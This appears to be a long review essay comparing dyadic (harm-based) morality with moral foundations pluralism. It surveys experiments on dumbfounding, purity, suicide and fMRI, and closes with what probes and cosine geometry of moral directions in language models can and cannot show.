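If every moral violation is a kind of harm, ratings of different kinds of violation should correlate. Ratings of violations of all five foundations formed a single reliable scale, with an internal consistency of 0.89. But several distinct, correlated concerns can also produce a figure that high, as can a general tendency to rate harshly or leniently.

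The theory also predicts that perceived harm explains how people compare different kinds of wrong. Participants had to say which was worse, a disloyal act such as burning the national flag in private, or an unfair one such as secretly pledging to hire only people of one's own race. Conservatives rated the disloyal acts as both more wrong and more harmful than liberals did. But completion would produce the same result if conservatives had first condemned the acts as disloyal and only then seen them as harmful.

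The last test had people sort words to measure indirectly what they associated with impure acts (incest, bestiality and prostitution). Moral foundations theory groups purity with loyalty, so Schein and Gray reasoned that people who moralize purity should associate these acts with disloyalty. Instead, the more people moralized the acts, the more they associated them with harm, whatever their politics. The test is clever, but all three acts can easily have victims and none has much to do with patriotism.

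In their SPSP essay, Schein and Gray add that liberals and conservatives differed significantly in only 12% of the paper's analyses, and then only slightly. This seems to contradict the large political differences that Graham and colleagues found with their questionnaire. Schein and Gray blame the questionnaire's purity items, which ask about sex and religion. They expect liberals would score higher if the items asked about organic food and vaccines.

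More recent work tries to explain why people differ in what they see as harmful. Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies of "assumptions of vulnerability", or beliefs about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. They sort the possible victims into four clusters: the environment, the "Othered", the powerful and the divine. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. This supports the theory more strongly than the single reliable scale does, because the studies compare the two accounts directly. Gray based the book *Outraged* (2025) on the same idea and hopes it will help opponents understand each other. A reviewer for Econlib doubts this, pointing out that mutual understanding did not end America's conflict with Nazi Germany.

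### What the theory unifies

Schein and Gray accept that there are many moral values, but not that each has its own mechanism. They broadly endorse the four basic claims of moral foundations theory.

Dyadic morality distinguishes holding a value from moralizing it. Most people value punctuality, but they think a candidate who is late for a job interview is foolish rather than immoral. They would judge a father more severely for being late to his daughter's wedding, because he hurts her. Similarly, liberals can agree that teenage sex violates the value of chastity without thinking it wrong. According to the theory, conservatives who do think it wrong see it as harmful.

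Since the agent, the patient and the damage can all vary, one template can produce many moral concerns. In a hypothetical example from Schein and Gray, five kinds of agent, 20 kinds of act and 15 kinds of patient would allow 1,500 kinds of moral judgment. *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) argues that people everywhere understand harm as a combination of intention, causation and suffering, but that culture affects where they see it. For example, a Brahmin son eating meat after his father's death is a purity violation in Shweder's work. Schein and colleagues point out that the son's community believes this condemns his father's soul to eternal suffering, so for people who share that belief, the act has a victim.

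Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has objected that the theory just replaces five modules with one for harm. Schein and Gray reply that they don't believe in a harm module either. They think people make moral judgments with abilities they also use outside morality, such as recognizing intentions, inferring causes and noticing pain.

They argue against separate mechanisms by citing correlations from the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire: 0.88 between authority and loyalty, 0.80 between purity and authority, and 0.72 between harm and fairness. But each correlation is between two binding foundations (authority, loyalty and purity) or between the two individualizing ones (harm and fairness), so the figures fit a theory with two broad concerns as well as they fit a theory with one.

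### Whether evidence could refute the theory

If harm can be spiritual, a nation can be a victim, and only the perception of the person judging matters, a monist could seemingly find harm behind any moral judgment.

Schein and Gray's idea of "intermediaries of harm" makes this worry more serious. They suggest that people may treat a value as if it were itself vulnerable. One of Shweder's informants in India explained that a widow who eats "hot" food will lose her sanctity. If losing sanctity counted as harm by itself, every purity violation would be harmful by definition, and pluralists would have nothing left to dispute. Schein and Gray avoid this by requiring that the loss lead to concrete suffering, as the informant believed it would. In 2018 they acknowledged that nobody had tested this part of the theory.

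Their general reply is that participants decide whether an act is harmful, so researchers can measure perceived harm and check whether it predicts condemnation. They say they would be proved wrong if intuitive perceptions of harm had no causal link to intuitive judgments of immorality after controlling for norms and feelings. They also predict that the link will be stronger when people have no time to reason, and that participants' own ratings of harm will predict their judgments better than the researchers' labels do.

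So the theory is refutable, but the main condition is too easy to meet, because pluralists also believe that seeing harm makes people condemn an act. The two sides disagree about whether anything else can. To test that, researchers would need to find acts that people sincerely consider harmless and still condemn. They could also compare impure and disloyal acts that seem equally harmful, abnormal and unpleasant, and see whether people condemn the impure ones more.

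Schein and colleagues once ruled out the first possibility, writing that "No one ever says 'It's harmless and wrong'." By 2018 Schein and Gray were claiming only a statistical relationship between perceived harm and moral judgment, with exceptions that are rare, unstable and hard to maintain. This is more plausible, but they don't say how many exceptions would be too many. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* criticizes them for appealing to prototypes while defining moral situations by necessary and sufficient conditions. Schein and Gray call their template fuzzy, which answers the criticism. However, a fuzzy template could also match an act that has no victim, if the act fit well in other respects.

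Schein and Gray's response to one awkward result is less reassuring. Emma Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese participants rated refusing an elderly person a seat on the bus as more immoral than murdering that person. Schein and Gray suspect that the researchers had measured politeness instead of morality. They may well be right, since it is hard to believe that anyone thinks murder is less wrong. But if they can reclassify a judgment as non-moral whenever harm fails to predict it, no evidence could count against their theory.

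Pratt and colleagues provide a better test, because they specified the victims in advance. They predicted that people would moralize health more if they thought poor health harmed the unhealthy person, specific other people or society. Among 700 Americans, only perceived harm to other people detectably predicted moralization, accounting for 25% of the variation. The three kinds of perceived harm correlate with one another, so the analysis may understate the other two. Still, the result matters because the theory relies on harm to the self and to society to explain many judgments about purity and loyalty.

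### An algebraic version

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the theory as equations without defending it against its rivals. The central equation is

$$W = k(A \times P \times H)^{\alpha},$$

where $W$ is how wrong an act seems, $A$ is the agent's perceived intentionality, $P$ is the patient's perceived vulnerability and $H$ is how clearly the action seems to cause harm. The exponent $\alpha$ represents a culture's sensitivity, and the weight $k$ depends on the kind of act.

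Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 10 for the smoking father. In the car, his intentionality might score 6, his daughter's vulnerability 9 and the harm caused by the smoke 5, so the product is 270. On the hillside, the only victim is his future self, whose vulnerability might score 3. If the other scores stay the same, the product is 90. With $k$ and $\alpha$ both set to 1, smoking in the car seems three times as wrong. With $\alpha = 2$, it seems nine times as wrong.

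Because the equation multiplies its factors, an act with no perceived victim has a wrongness of zero whatever the value of $k$, so perceived harm is necessary. But perceived harm alone determines wrongness only if $k$ is the same for every kind of act, and Varshney lets $k$ be larger for acts that break a sacred taboo. Two acts that seem equally harmful could then differ in wrongness because one is taboo. A pluralist might call that difference sanctity. Schein and Gray also allow for such a difference, since they say that norms and disgust can amplify condemnation once people have moralized an act.

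Writing the theory as equations also exposes gaps in it. Gray and colleagues found that people tend to see someone as either a doer or a victim, a tendency the researchers call moral typecasting. Varshney expresses this as $A \propto 1/P$. But if these are the same $A$ and $P$ as in the main equation, their product is constant, and neither intention nor vulnerability can affect how wrong an act seems. The rule makes sense only if it relates one person's intentionality to that same person's vulnerability, which would require different symbols from those in the main equation.

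Groups raise a similar difficulty. Varshney says that when a crime has no victim, people imagine society as the victim, but also that a group's vulnerability is effectively zero because groups cannot feel. According to the equation, a victim with no vulnerability cannot make an act wrong. For the equation to explain why a patriot objects to cleaning a bathroom with the flag, the patriot would have to think that a country can be hurt.

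Varshney ran no experiments on people or language models. Varshney proposes having a language model read a description of an event, identify the agent, the patient and the harm, and rate each of them. The equation would then calculate the wrongness. Varshney also suggests estimating a being's vulnerability from how close its name is to words like "victim" and "pain" in a model's embedding space, where words with similar meanings have similar coordinates. Even if this worked well, it would not show that language models judge by a dyadic template, because the model would only supply the numbers from which the equation calculates wrongness.

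## Human experiments on harmless wrongs and purity

*Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It* (Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman, 2023) points out that supporters of dyadic morality test the claim that people perceive harm whenever they judge an act immoral. Pluralists have proposed many counterexamples, most of them involving sex, corpses or religion. Monists usually reply that the people who condemned these acts did see harm in them, even if the researchers meant the acts to be harmless.

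### Moral dumbfounding

In 2000 Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about 30 American undergraduates on a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on vacation. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer argued against each reason a student gave for condemning them. If a student worried about birth defects, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception.

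At first, 80% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK. By the end of the interview, 68% still said so, although they had failed to defend the judgment. Some admitted that they could not explain why it was wrong but said they just knew it was. Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Students made such admissions much less often about Heinz, a man in one of Kohlberg's dilemmas who steals a drug to save his dying wife. Pluralists see moral dumbfounding as evidence against harm-based monism, because students who objected only to the harm should have changed their minds once the interviewer had ruled it out.

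But the students may not have believed the story. They may reasonably have doubted that two siblings slept together and felt only closer, or thought that the siblings took a foolish risk and were lucky. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many participants were not convinced that the act was harmless. The researchers set aside everyone who gave harm as a reason or agreed that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, then questioned the few who remained. Only one of the 53 participants was still dumbfounded.

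This is a strong objection to the idea that people condemn incest for no reason, but it only partly helps the monist. Someone who thinks Julie and Mark did wrong simply because siblings must not sleep together has a reason other than harm. Royzman and colleagues count such people as evidence against dumbfounding, but a pluralist could also count them as evidence against monism.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that the exclusions were too strict. Ticking a box to say that an act might cause harm does not show that someone condemned it for that reason. The researchers therefore also checked whether participants mentioned harm unprompted and applied the same reasoning to other cases. Few participants did all three, and dumbfounding reappeared.

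People may also be thinking about what the act reveals about Julie and Mark. Uhlmann and Zhu (2014) found that participants were more often dumbfounded when justifying their judgment of a harmless but offensive act than when justifying their judgment of a harmful one. They were dumbfounded less often in the harmless case when they had to justify their judgment of the person's character instead of the act. Fitouchi and colleagues (2023) suggest that people condemn such acts as signs of other antisocial behavior that could endanger those around the person. If they are right, harm matters to the judgment even though the act itself has no victim. Whether this supports monism depends on whether expected future harm counts as perceived harm.

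### Victims under time pressure

Pluralists usually suppose that people condemn a victimless act first and think of a victim later, when they need a justification. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward (2014) argued that people think of a victim first, and need time and effort to conclude that an immoral act has none.

In the first of their five studies, participants judged whether ostensibly harmless wrongs, such as having sex with a corpse, had victims. Those who had to answer quickly saw more victims than those who did not, the opposite of what would be expected if people invented victims through deliberate reasoning. The next two studies found that harmless wrongs brought ideas of harm to mind, and the last two found that such wrongs made people perceive more suffering.

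This is good evidence that the victims are not just excuses, but weaker evidence that people condemn the acts because of the victims. Gray and colleagues say that dyadic completion, the filling in of a missing victim, is automatic, so a person could condemn an act as disgusting and see a victim almost immediately afterwards, well within the time limit. This is why Haidt, Graham and Ditto can accept the claims about completion in their reply on the SPSP blog and remain pluralists.

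Time pressure may not reveal intuitions. *Rushing towards virtue* describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans answered questions designed to detect whether people present themselves in a flattering light. Those who had to answer quickly gave more socially desirable answers. If saying that necrophilia has a victim seems more respectable, people in a hurry might say it because they want to look good.

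There is also some evidence against the prediction that harm and condemnation are most closely linked when people have no time to reason. *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2014) compared the faster half of its participants with the slower half. The correlation between perceived harm and immorality was 0.29 in the faster half and 0.45 in the slower half. However, nobody told the participants to hurry, so the two halves may have differed in other ways.

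### Intent and amount

If purity is a separate moral concern, people might also judge purity violations by different rules. In *When ignorance is no excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) tested whether people weigh intent differently when judging harm and purity violations. They wrote stories in which someone causes harm, for example by serving peanuts to a person with a peanut allergy, and stories in which someone commits incest. In some versions the person acts knowingly, and in others by accident, as when a man doesn't know that the woman he is sleeping with is his sister.

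Intent mattered for both kinds of act but much more for harm. Participants judged accidental harm less wrong than accidental incest, but they judged a failed attempt to harm someone worse than attempted incest with someone who turned out not to be a sibling. FORRT's record of replications lists a successful one from 2021 that repeated most of the original experiments. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017) review related evidence that people have trouble imagining circumstances that would excuse a purity violation. They also report that learning an act was accidental reduces disgust at impurity less than it reduces anger at harm.

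The smaller role of intent in purity judgments is awkward for dyadic morality, which treats intention as part of the template for every moral judgment. Still, people may rely less on intent for reasons unrelated to purity. American courts convict drivers of speeding whether or not they knew how fast they were going, but this gives little reason to think that people have a separate moral sense for traffic offenses. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews how reliance on intentions varies across people, judgments and situations, and attributes the variation to a system that gives intentions more or less weight depending on the advantages and drawbacks of doing so. A monist could accept this explanation and still hold that the system detects harm.

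Rottman and Young (2019) found a similar difference for the amount of wrongdoing. Participants judged harmful acts much more severely when someone did them often or on a large scale, but this mattered much less for impure acts. They judged eating a small piece of a dead person to be nearly as bad as eating a large piece. Rottman and Young proposed that people react to any trace of impurity, much as they might refuse soup that a cockroach had briefly touched. If people condemned cannibalism in proportion to the harm they saw in it, they should usually judge eating more to be worse.

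### Suicide

Suicide is a useful test because it is plainly harmful. If people condemn it for some reason other than harm, the lack of a victim can't explain why.

In *Tainting the soul*, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) gave American adults invented obituaries of people who had died by suicide or homicide. Participants rated how wrong the death was, how much harm it had caused, and whether it had tainted the dead person's soul. For homicide, perceived harm was the only rating that predicted moral judgment. For suicide, perceived harm to the self, to others or to God did not reliably predict moral judgment, but belief in a tainted soul did. So did participants' general concern about purity, measured with a separate questionnaire.

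In the second study, Rottman and colleagues found that purity predicted condemnation of suicide even after they controlled for religiosity and political conservatism, and even among nonreligious liberals. Religion could have explained the link, since many religions forbid suicide, and more religious people did condemn it more (a correlation of 0.49), as did more conservative people (0.44).

Gray replied that harm did predict judgments of suicide and that Rottman and colleagues had missed this because their samples were too small and their exclusions too restrictive. They had removed the fastest participants, who might have been answering most intuitively, and kept an outlier that distorted one study. Rottman and colleagues redid the analysis, this time excluding no one for speed and using a stricter rule for outliers. Across six studies, ratings of impurity uniquely explained 34.5% of the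 variation in moral judgment, compared with 5.6% for ratings of harm. In the four studies that used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the purity score explained 30.3% and the harm score 0.0%.

So Gray was partly right, because harm made a small contribution, but purity's was about six times as large. Schein and Gray insist that participants decide what counts as harm, and these participants rated harm separately from purity. This counts against the monist reply that a tainted soul is a damaged soul and therefore a victim.

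Other objections to the suicide findings are stronger. The percentages include only what each rating explains by itself and leave out what harm and impurity explain jointly. People who already think suicide is immoral may also call it impure just to express their disapproval. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that all the participants were American and that the researchers had not shown that beliefs about purity cause the condemnation. Rottman and colleagues suggest a compromise in which concerns about purity produce the judgment and people come to see harm as a result.

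### Strange scenarios and severe ones

Gray and Jonathan Keeney offered a more general explanation of these differences in *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015). They argued that researchers had compared ordinary, serious harms such as murder with bizarre, milder offenses such as masturbating with a dead chicken. Differences between the two sets of stories might therefore come from their strangeness or severity instead of purity.

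Suppose a researcher finds that people rate harmful acts as much worse when done on a larger scale, but impure acts as hardly any worse. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Act | Type | Strangeness (1–7) | Severity (1–7) | Increase in wrongness on a larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger | Harm | 2 | 6 | 12 points |
| Eating a dead pet | Purity | 6 | 3 | 1 point |
| Slapping a stranger with a wet fish | Harm | 6 | 3 | ? |

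With only the first two acts, the researcher cannot tell whether scale matters less for eating the pet because the act is impure, strange, or mild. Slapping someone with a fish can help separate these explanations, since it is as strange and as mild as eating the pet but is otherwise an ordinary harm. If slapping more people adds about 12 points, purity probably explains the difference, but if it adds about 1 point, strangeness or mildness probably does.

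The same problem can arise with a language model, where a direction meant to represent purity may partly represent strangeness.

Gray and Keeney tried to remove the confound by using more naturalistic scenarios. On the SPSP blog, Schein and Gray report that the cognitive differences between harm and impurity then disappeared, and that ratings of the two correlated at 0.87. They say psychometricians would question whether ratings that correlate so highly measure two things. But Gray and Keeney argued that participants use "impure" as little more than a synonym for "immoral". If so, that would weaken the suicide studies. It would also weaken the argument from the correlation, which might show only that people consider harmful acts immoral.

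Graham replied in the same issue of the journal, and Gray and Keeney answered with *Disconfirming Moral Foundations Theory on Its Own Terms*. Haidt, Graham and Ditto continued the argument on the SPSP blog, where they compared dyadic morality to a Volkswagen diesel, which behaved differently during emissions tests. In 2012 Gray and colleagues had written that people understand all morality "through the lens of harm". When Schein and Gray tested the theory in 2015, the hypothesis had become that harm is central to moral judgment, meaning more important, frequent or accessible than other concerns. That hypothesis is compatible with pluralism.

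Haidt, Graham and Ditto also objected to how Schein and Gray had looked for political differences. Schein and Gray's samples had only 79 to 111 people, and they counted everyone who wasn't a liberal, including moderates, as a conservative. Small samples and mixed groups both make real differences harder to detect, so finding few significant ones between liberals and conservatives was not very informative. Both objections seem right to the extent that Schein and Gray were arguing against any separate moral concern, but neither answers the point about strange scenarios.

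*Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025), a master's project at the University of Minnesota Duluth, tested that point by making harmful acts strange. Instead of punching someone, for example, a person throws a microwave at a cow or releases a hungry circus bear inside an elementary school. In a pilot study, 176 people rated possible scenarios for harm, impurity and strangeness. Boots then chose ten ordinary harms, ten strange harms and ten purity violations. The strange harms were about as harmful as the ordinary ones and about as strange as the purity violations.

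In the main experiment, 314 Americans rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 1 to 100. They read a version of each act with either a small or a large amount of wrongdoing, such as one corpse or 20. Boots preregistered the design and analysis.

| Type of act | Wrongness, small amount | Wrongness, large amount | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 68.5 | 80.2 | 0.39 |
| Strange harm | 72.7 | 81.9 | 0.27 |
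| Purity violation | 73.4 | 75.3 | 0.02 |

Participants judged strange harms much more severely when the amount was larger, as they did ordinary harms. If strangeness explained the whole difference between harm and purity, amount would have mattered as little for strange harms as for purity violations. Boots therefore concludes that strangeness can't explain why amount matters so little for purity. This is mostly right, but amount had a significantly smaller effect for strange harms than for ordinary ones. By Boots's estimates, strangeness accounts for roughly a third of the gap between harm and purity (3.2 of 10.4 points).

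The first column may be an even bigger problem for monists. Participants in the pilot had rated the purity violations significantly less harmful than either set of harms, yet people judged the small purity violations at least as wrong as the small harms. This makes it hard to argue that the purity scenarios were less serious, or to explain the judgments by perceived harm alone. Schein and Gray could still appeal to disgust, since they say negative feelings amplify condemnation.

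The complete experiment would also need purity violations that are not strange. Boots left these out because critics of purity research had argued that purity violations are inherently strange. Harm could also explain the result. Twenty people can suffer 20 times as much as one, but corpses can't suffer, so touching more of them may not seem to add harm. To test this, a researcher would need to ask the same people how harmful each version was.

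Another criticism is that the term "purity" groups together different concerns. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, count about nine meanings of the word in the literature, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They think the acts called impure have little in common except that they do not obviously hurt another person. If so, a finding about corpses may not apply to blasphemy. But a pluralist could accept this and divide purity into several concerns, just as Atari and colleagues divided fairness into equality and proportionality.

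*Monism and pluralism in morality* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists the status of purity and the explanation of dumbfounding among the points that monists and pluralists still dispute.

### Which judgments predict wrongness

Most of the purity studies compare a single concern with harm. Piazza, Sousa, Joshua Rottman and Stylianos Syropoulos (2019) instead measured several concerns at once, in four studies that Piazza and Sousa summarize in their SPSP essay. They call the ratings appraisals, meaning a person's assessments of particular aspects of an act.

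In the first study, participants thought of wrongs from their own lives, which avoids the problem of strange scenarios. They rated how wrong each act was and scored it on ten scales, which the researchers grouped into injustice, harm, disrespect for authority, disloyalty and impurity. For injustice, participants rated how unfair, unjust, dishonest and selfish the act was. For harm, they rated whether it caused pain or reduced someone's well-being. Injustice ratings predicted wrongness far better than the other ratings, including harm.

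In the later studies, American and Greek participants rated ten acts that the researchers chose. Injustice again had the broadest influence, and impurity made an important contribution of its own. Harm mattered for some acts but added very little overall. Disrespect for authority contributed a little, more in Greece than in America, and disloyalty hardly mattered.

Piazza and Sousa conclude that harm-based monism is "clearly incorrect". They are almost as critical of moral foundations theory, since some of its five foundations predicted little or nothing. They favor a pluralism in which injustice matters most and people can appraise one act in several ways at once. For example, someone might condemn a worker who sabotages a boss because the sabotage is selfish, hurts the boss and shows disrespect.

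They also argue that harm can't be enough to make an act wrong, because people approve of many harmful acts. For example, most people object to punishing a criminal or hitting an attacker in self-defense only if the punishment or the blow seems unjust. Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow raised a similar objection to dyadic morality in *The Puzzle of Wrongless Harms* (2022). They also challenged Piazza and Sousa's own view with cases in which people did harm and put their own interests first, but participants did not judge their actions wrong. Kürthy pointed out in reply that the view depends on perceived injustice, not selfishness, and that Royzman and Borislow had not measured perceived injustice directly.

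These studies raise a difficulty for harm-based monism, but "clearly incorrect" is too strong. Piazza and Sousa define harm as causing pain or suffering. Schein and Gray's definition also requires an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim, and someone who considers an act selfish or dishonest has probably already decided that the agent meant to take advantage of somebody. Some of what the researchers count as injustice may therefore be harm by Schein and Gray's definition. "Unjust" may also be close to a synonym for "wrong", as Gray and Keeney said of "impure", in which case it would predict ratings of wrongness very well without explaining them.

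Perceived harm also predicts moral judgment better on other topics. When Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that many Americans oppose genetically modified food absolutely and out of disgust, Gray and Schein reanalyzed the data. They stated in the title of their 2016 commentary that harm predicts moral judgment 30 times better than disgust. Purity is the best predictor for suicide, harm for modified food, and injustice for everyday wrongs, so a study's conclusion depends heavily on which acts researchers include.

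The answer may also depend on the person. Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes tools for better reasoning, had people judge many scenarios and fitted a separate statistical model to each person's judgments, using 15 dimensions. For most people, about eight dimensions were enough to predict their judgments of new scenarios, but not the same eight for everyone. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers might find a subset of people who call an act wrong only when they perceive harm. Monism could then be true of only some people, and averaging over all of a study's participants would hide this.

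### Brain imaging

A person's ratings cannot show whether two judgments came from the same process, so some researchers have looked for differences in brain activity using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of how active each brain region is.

In *A Functional Neuroimaging Investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, Khoudary and colleagues (2022) scanned people's brains while they judged violations of the different moral foundations and of ordinary social norms. Brain activity distinguished moral violations from social ones, and it also distinguished purity, loyalty, physical harm and fairness from the other foundations. Purity violations were consistently associated with activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. But activity distinguished the individualizing foundations from the binding ones only when the researchers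 left authority out of the binding group. They call the results partial evidence for modularity.

Hopp and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations Elicit Shared and Dissociable Cortical Activation Modulated by Political Ideology*, scanned 64 people during a similar task. They first compared how active each brain region was. Regions that people use to think about other people's minds were more active when participants judged moral violations of any kind than when they judged breaches of convention. The researchers then trained a classifier on activity patterns across many small volumes of the brain and found that each foundation had a distinguishable pattern spread throughout the cortex. Participants' political views also affected how their brains responded to the foundations.

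Two patterns of brain activity can differ even if the same regions are active overall. Suppose two small volumes of the brain have activity levels of 6 and 4 when someone reads about betrayal, and 4 and 6 when that person reads about cruelty. The average is 5 in both cases, so comparing averages would show no difference, but a classifier could tell the two patterns apart.

These findings don't securely support either monism or pluralism. Monists can cite the shared regions, particularly because, according to dyadic morality, people judge acts by thinking about an agent's intentions and a victim's feelings. But people use these regions to think about minds in all sorts of situations, so the overlap doesn't show that they are looking for harm. Pluralists can cite the separate patterns, but the classifier, like a linear probe in a language model, may be detecting differences in subject matter.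 If one story mentions a corpse and another a boss, the patterns could differ even if people condemned both acts for the same reason. Comparing moral violations with breaches of convention removes some of what all the stories have in common, but not the differences in subject matter between foundations.

### Whether to count values at all

Beal (2020) argues in *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?* that no set of basic values can adequately explain the breadth of morality, though monists and pluralists both assume that one can. Beal thinks psychologists should look instead at "ontological frames", roughly the ways people understand what kinds of things exist and what they are.

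People with the same values may judge an act differently because they disagree about the facts. An example from Giner-Sorolla and colleagues illustrates this, though they use it to make a different point. In twentieth-century Spain, a left-wing radical refuses to take off his hat as a procession passes carrying the Eucharist. An observer who sees a wafer thinks the man is being eccentric or perhaps rude, while a Catholic who sees the literal body of Christ thinks he is insulting God. A pluralist might say that the Catholic cares more about sanctity, and a monist that the Catholic sees a victim, but the observers' different beliefs about the Eucharist could explain their disagreement even if their values were exactly the same.

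Schein and Gray could accept much of this, since they already say that people differ in what they think can be hurt. Beal's proposal goes further by treating beliefs about what exists as basic and values as dependent on them. Experiments on harmless wrongs are still needed, because we could know that two people both believe the wafer is the body of Christ without knowing whether they condemn the man for hurting God or for disrespecting something sacred.

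## What each theory predicts for a model trained on human text

Psychologists can change the stories that participants read, but they can't remove someone's perception of harm to see whether that person still condemns the act. Researchers can try something close to this with a language model. How much they would learn about people depends on how much of human moral judgment is reflected in the text that models learn from.

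Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, tested whether people's moral concerns are visible in their writing. They collected 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 people who had also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and tried to predict each person's scores from the posts. Using BERT, an early language model, to represent the posts, they explained 20.9% of the variation in purity scores, 18.8% for authority, 11.7% for loyalty, 8.8% for care and 3.2% for fairness. Explicitly moral words, such as "sacred" and "loyal", explained roughly half as much or less. This suggests that much of what people write contains traces of their moral concerns, so representing those concerns would be of some use in predicting the text.

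The traces differ a lot in strength, partly because the questionnaire measures some concerns more reliably than others. Reliability ranged from 0.64 for fairness to 0.87 for purity, and the more reliable scores were also more predictable. But if we divide each percentage by the score's reliability, purity is still almost five times as predictable as fairness. A model might therefore represent fairness less distinctly than purity simply because people's writing reveals less about it.

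In *The Meanings of Morality*, Hoover, Horton and Dehghani applied factor analysis to vectors that represent moral terms, reasoning that natural language reflects the constructs behind people's moral beliefs. But text records how people talk about right and wrong, which may differ from how they judge it. Someone who is simply disgusted by the woman cleaning her bathroom with the flag might write that she insulted the soldiers who died for it, because naming a victim makes a better argument. Text would then refer to harm more often than people's judgments depend on it. Text could also make moral judgment look more varied than it is. English has separate words for treason, blasphemy and cruelty, so a model has to learn when people use each one, even if people condemn all three for the harm they see. Web text almost certainly includes descriptions of moral foundations theory too, so a model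 could have learned the five foundations from what psychologists wrote about them.

Yu and colleagues argue that separable moral directions in language models support pluralism over harm-based accounts. In an appendix, though, they caution that how the foundations group inside the models does not directly test moral foundations theory as an account of human cognition. This caution seems right, and it also applies to the separability of the directions.

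### A shared part and a specific part

Suppose that the direction for each moral foundation has one part in common with all the others and one part of its own:

$$d_i = \sqrt{c}\,s + \sqrt{1-c}\,u_i.$$

Here $s$ is the shared vector and $u_i$ is the vector specific to foundation $i$. All these vectors have length 1, and the specific vectors are at right angles to $s$ and to one another. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each direction's squared length that comes from the shared part. With $c = 0.25$, for example, the direction for care is $0.5s + 0.87u_{\text{care}}$.

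To find the cosine between two foundations, we multiply their directions together. Every term that pairs vectors at right angles vanishes, which leaves

$$d_i \cdot d_j = c\,(s \cdot s) = c.$$

So every pair of foundations has a cosine of exactly $c$.

Principal component analysis is another way to look for a shared part. It finds the line that accounts for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, which for $k$ directions of length 1 is $k$. When all the cosines are equal and positive, the best line runs along the sum of the directions. Each direction has a dot product of $1 + (k-1)c$ with that sum, and the sum's squared length is $k[1 + (k-1)c]$. Each direction's squared projection onto the line is therefore

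$$\frac{[1+(k-1)c]^2}{k[1+(k-1)c]} = \frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}.$$

This fraction is the same for every direction, so it is also the fraction of the total that the first principal component accounts for. With six foundations and $c = 0.25$, it is $2.25/6 = 0.375$. For six unrelated directions, it would be about 0.167.

Once we know the average cosine, a large first component therefore adds no evidence for a shared part, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. Counting dimensions is even less informative if the analyst first subtracts the average direction, as Reblitz-Richardson does. The six resulting vectors sum to zero and spread evenly over five dimensions, whether $c$ was 0.1 or 0.9. Six random directions would also span five dimensions after their average was subtracted.

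Moral concepts may not all share an ingredient even if every pair of them has a positive cosine. For example, a model might represent cruelty as pain plus disgust, disobedience as pain plus rule-breaking, and defilement as disgust plus rule-breaking. If the three ingredients are at right angles and equally strong, every pair of concepts has a cosine of 0.5, yet no ingredient appears in all three concepts. A pluralist could explain a shared component as a set of partial overlaps like these.

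### Collapse, isolation and integration

In the formula, $c$ is close to 1 for collapse, close to 0 for isolation, and in between for integration. Reblitz-Richardson sets the threshold for collapse at an average cosine of 0.95, and also expects the cosines in an integrated model to vary with how the concepts are related.

Monism and pluralism are both compatible with integration, in which a model's moral representations are distinct but related. Monism does not require them to collapse into one, because a model that judged by Varshney's equations for dyadic morality might use separate directions for the agent's intention, the patient's vulnerability and the harm. Pluralists accept that people can see one act as both harmful and degrading, so they should expect the foundations to overlap rather than be isolated.

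Ordinary concepts show a similar pattern. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between a general concept and a more specific one, such as "mammal" and "dog". The difference between "dog" and "mammal" is roughly at right angles to "mammal". If care and loyalty were arranged like "dog" and "cat", this would show that the model treats both as kinds of moral concern, which nobody disputes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduces the pattern with a model based only on which words occur together, and concludes that the geometry need not be evidence of a dedicated mechanism.

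Errors in estimating the directions also make collapse hard to observe. Suppose each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors for different foundations are unrelated. The measured cosine between two foundations will then be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the true one. In a completely collapsed model, the true cosine is 1, so the measured cosine would be about 0.64, well below the threshold of 0.95.

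### What a successful probe leaves open

Monists and pluralists both expect a linear probe to recognize sentences about disloyalty, because stories about betrayal use different words from stories about cruelty. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would be bad at predicting the next word.

Probes also succeed very easily. Reblitz-Richardson trained each one on 64 sentences, with 2,048 numbers per activation. With so few sentences relative to numbers, a linear probe can almost always sort its training sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its accuracy on new sentences counts as evidence, and even perfect accuracy there doesn't show whether the concepts share a part. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for six non-moral concepts, including tense and grammaticality. Each probe reached perfect accuracy on new sentences in at least one layer, but the average cosine between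 their directions was only 0.013.

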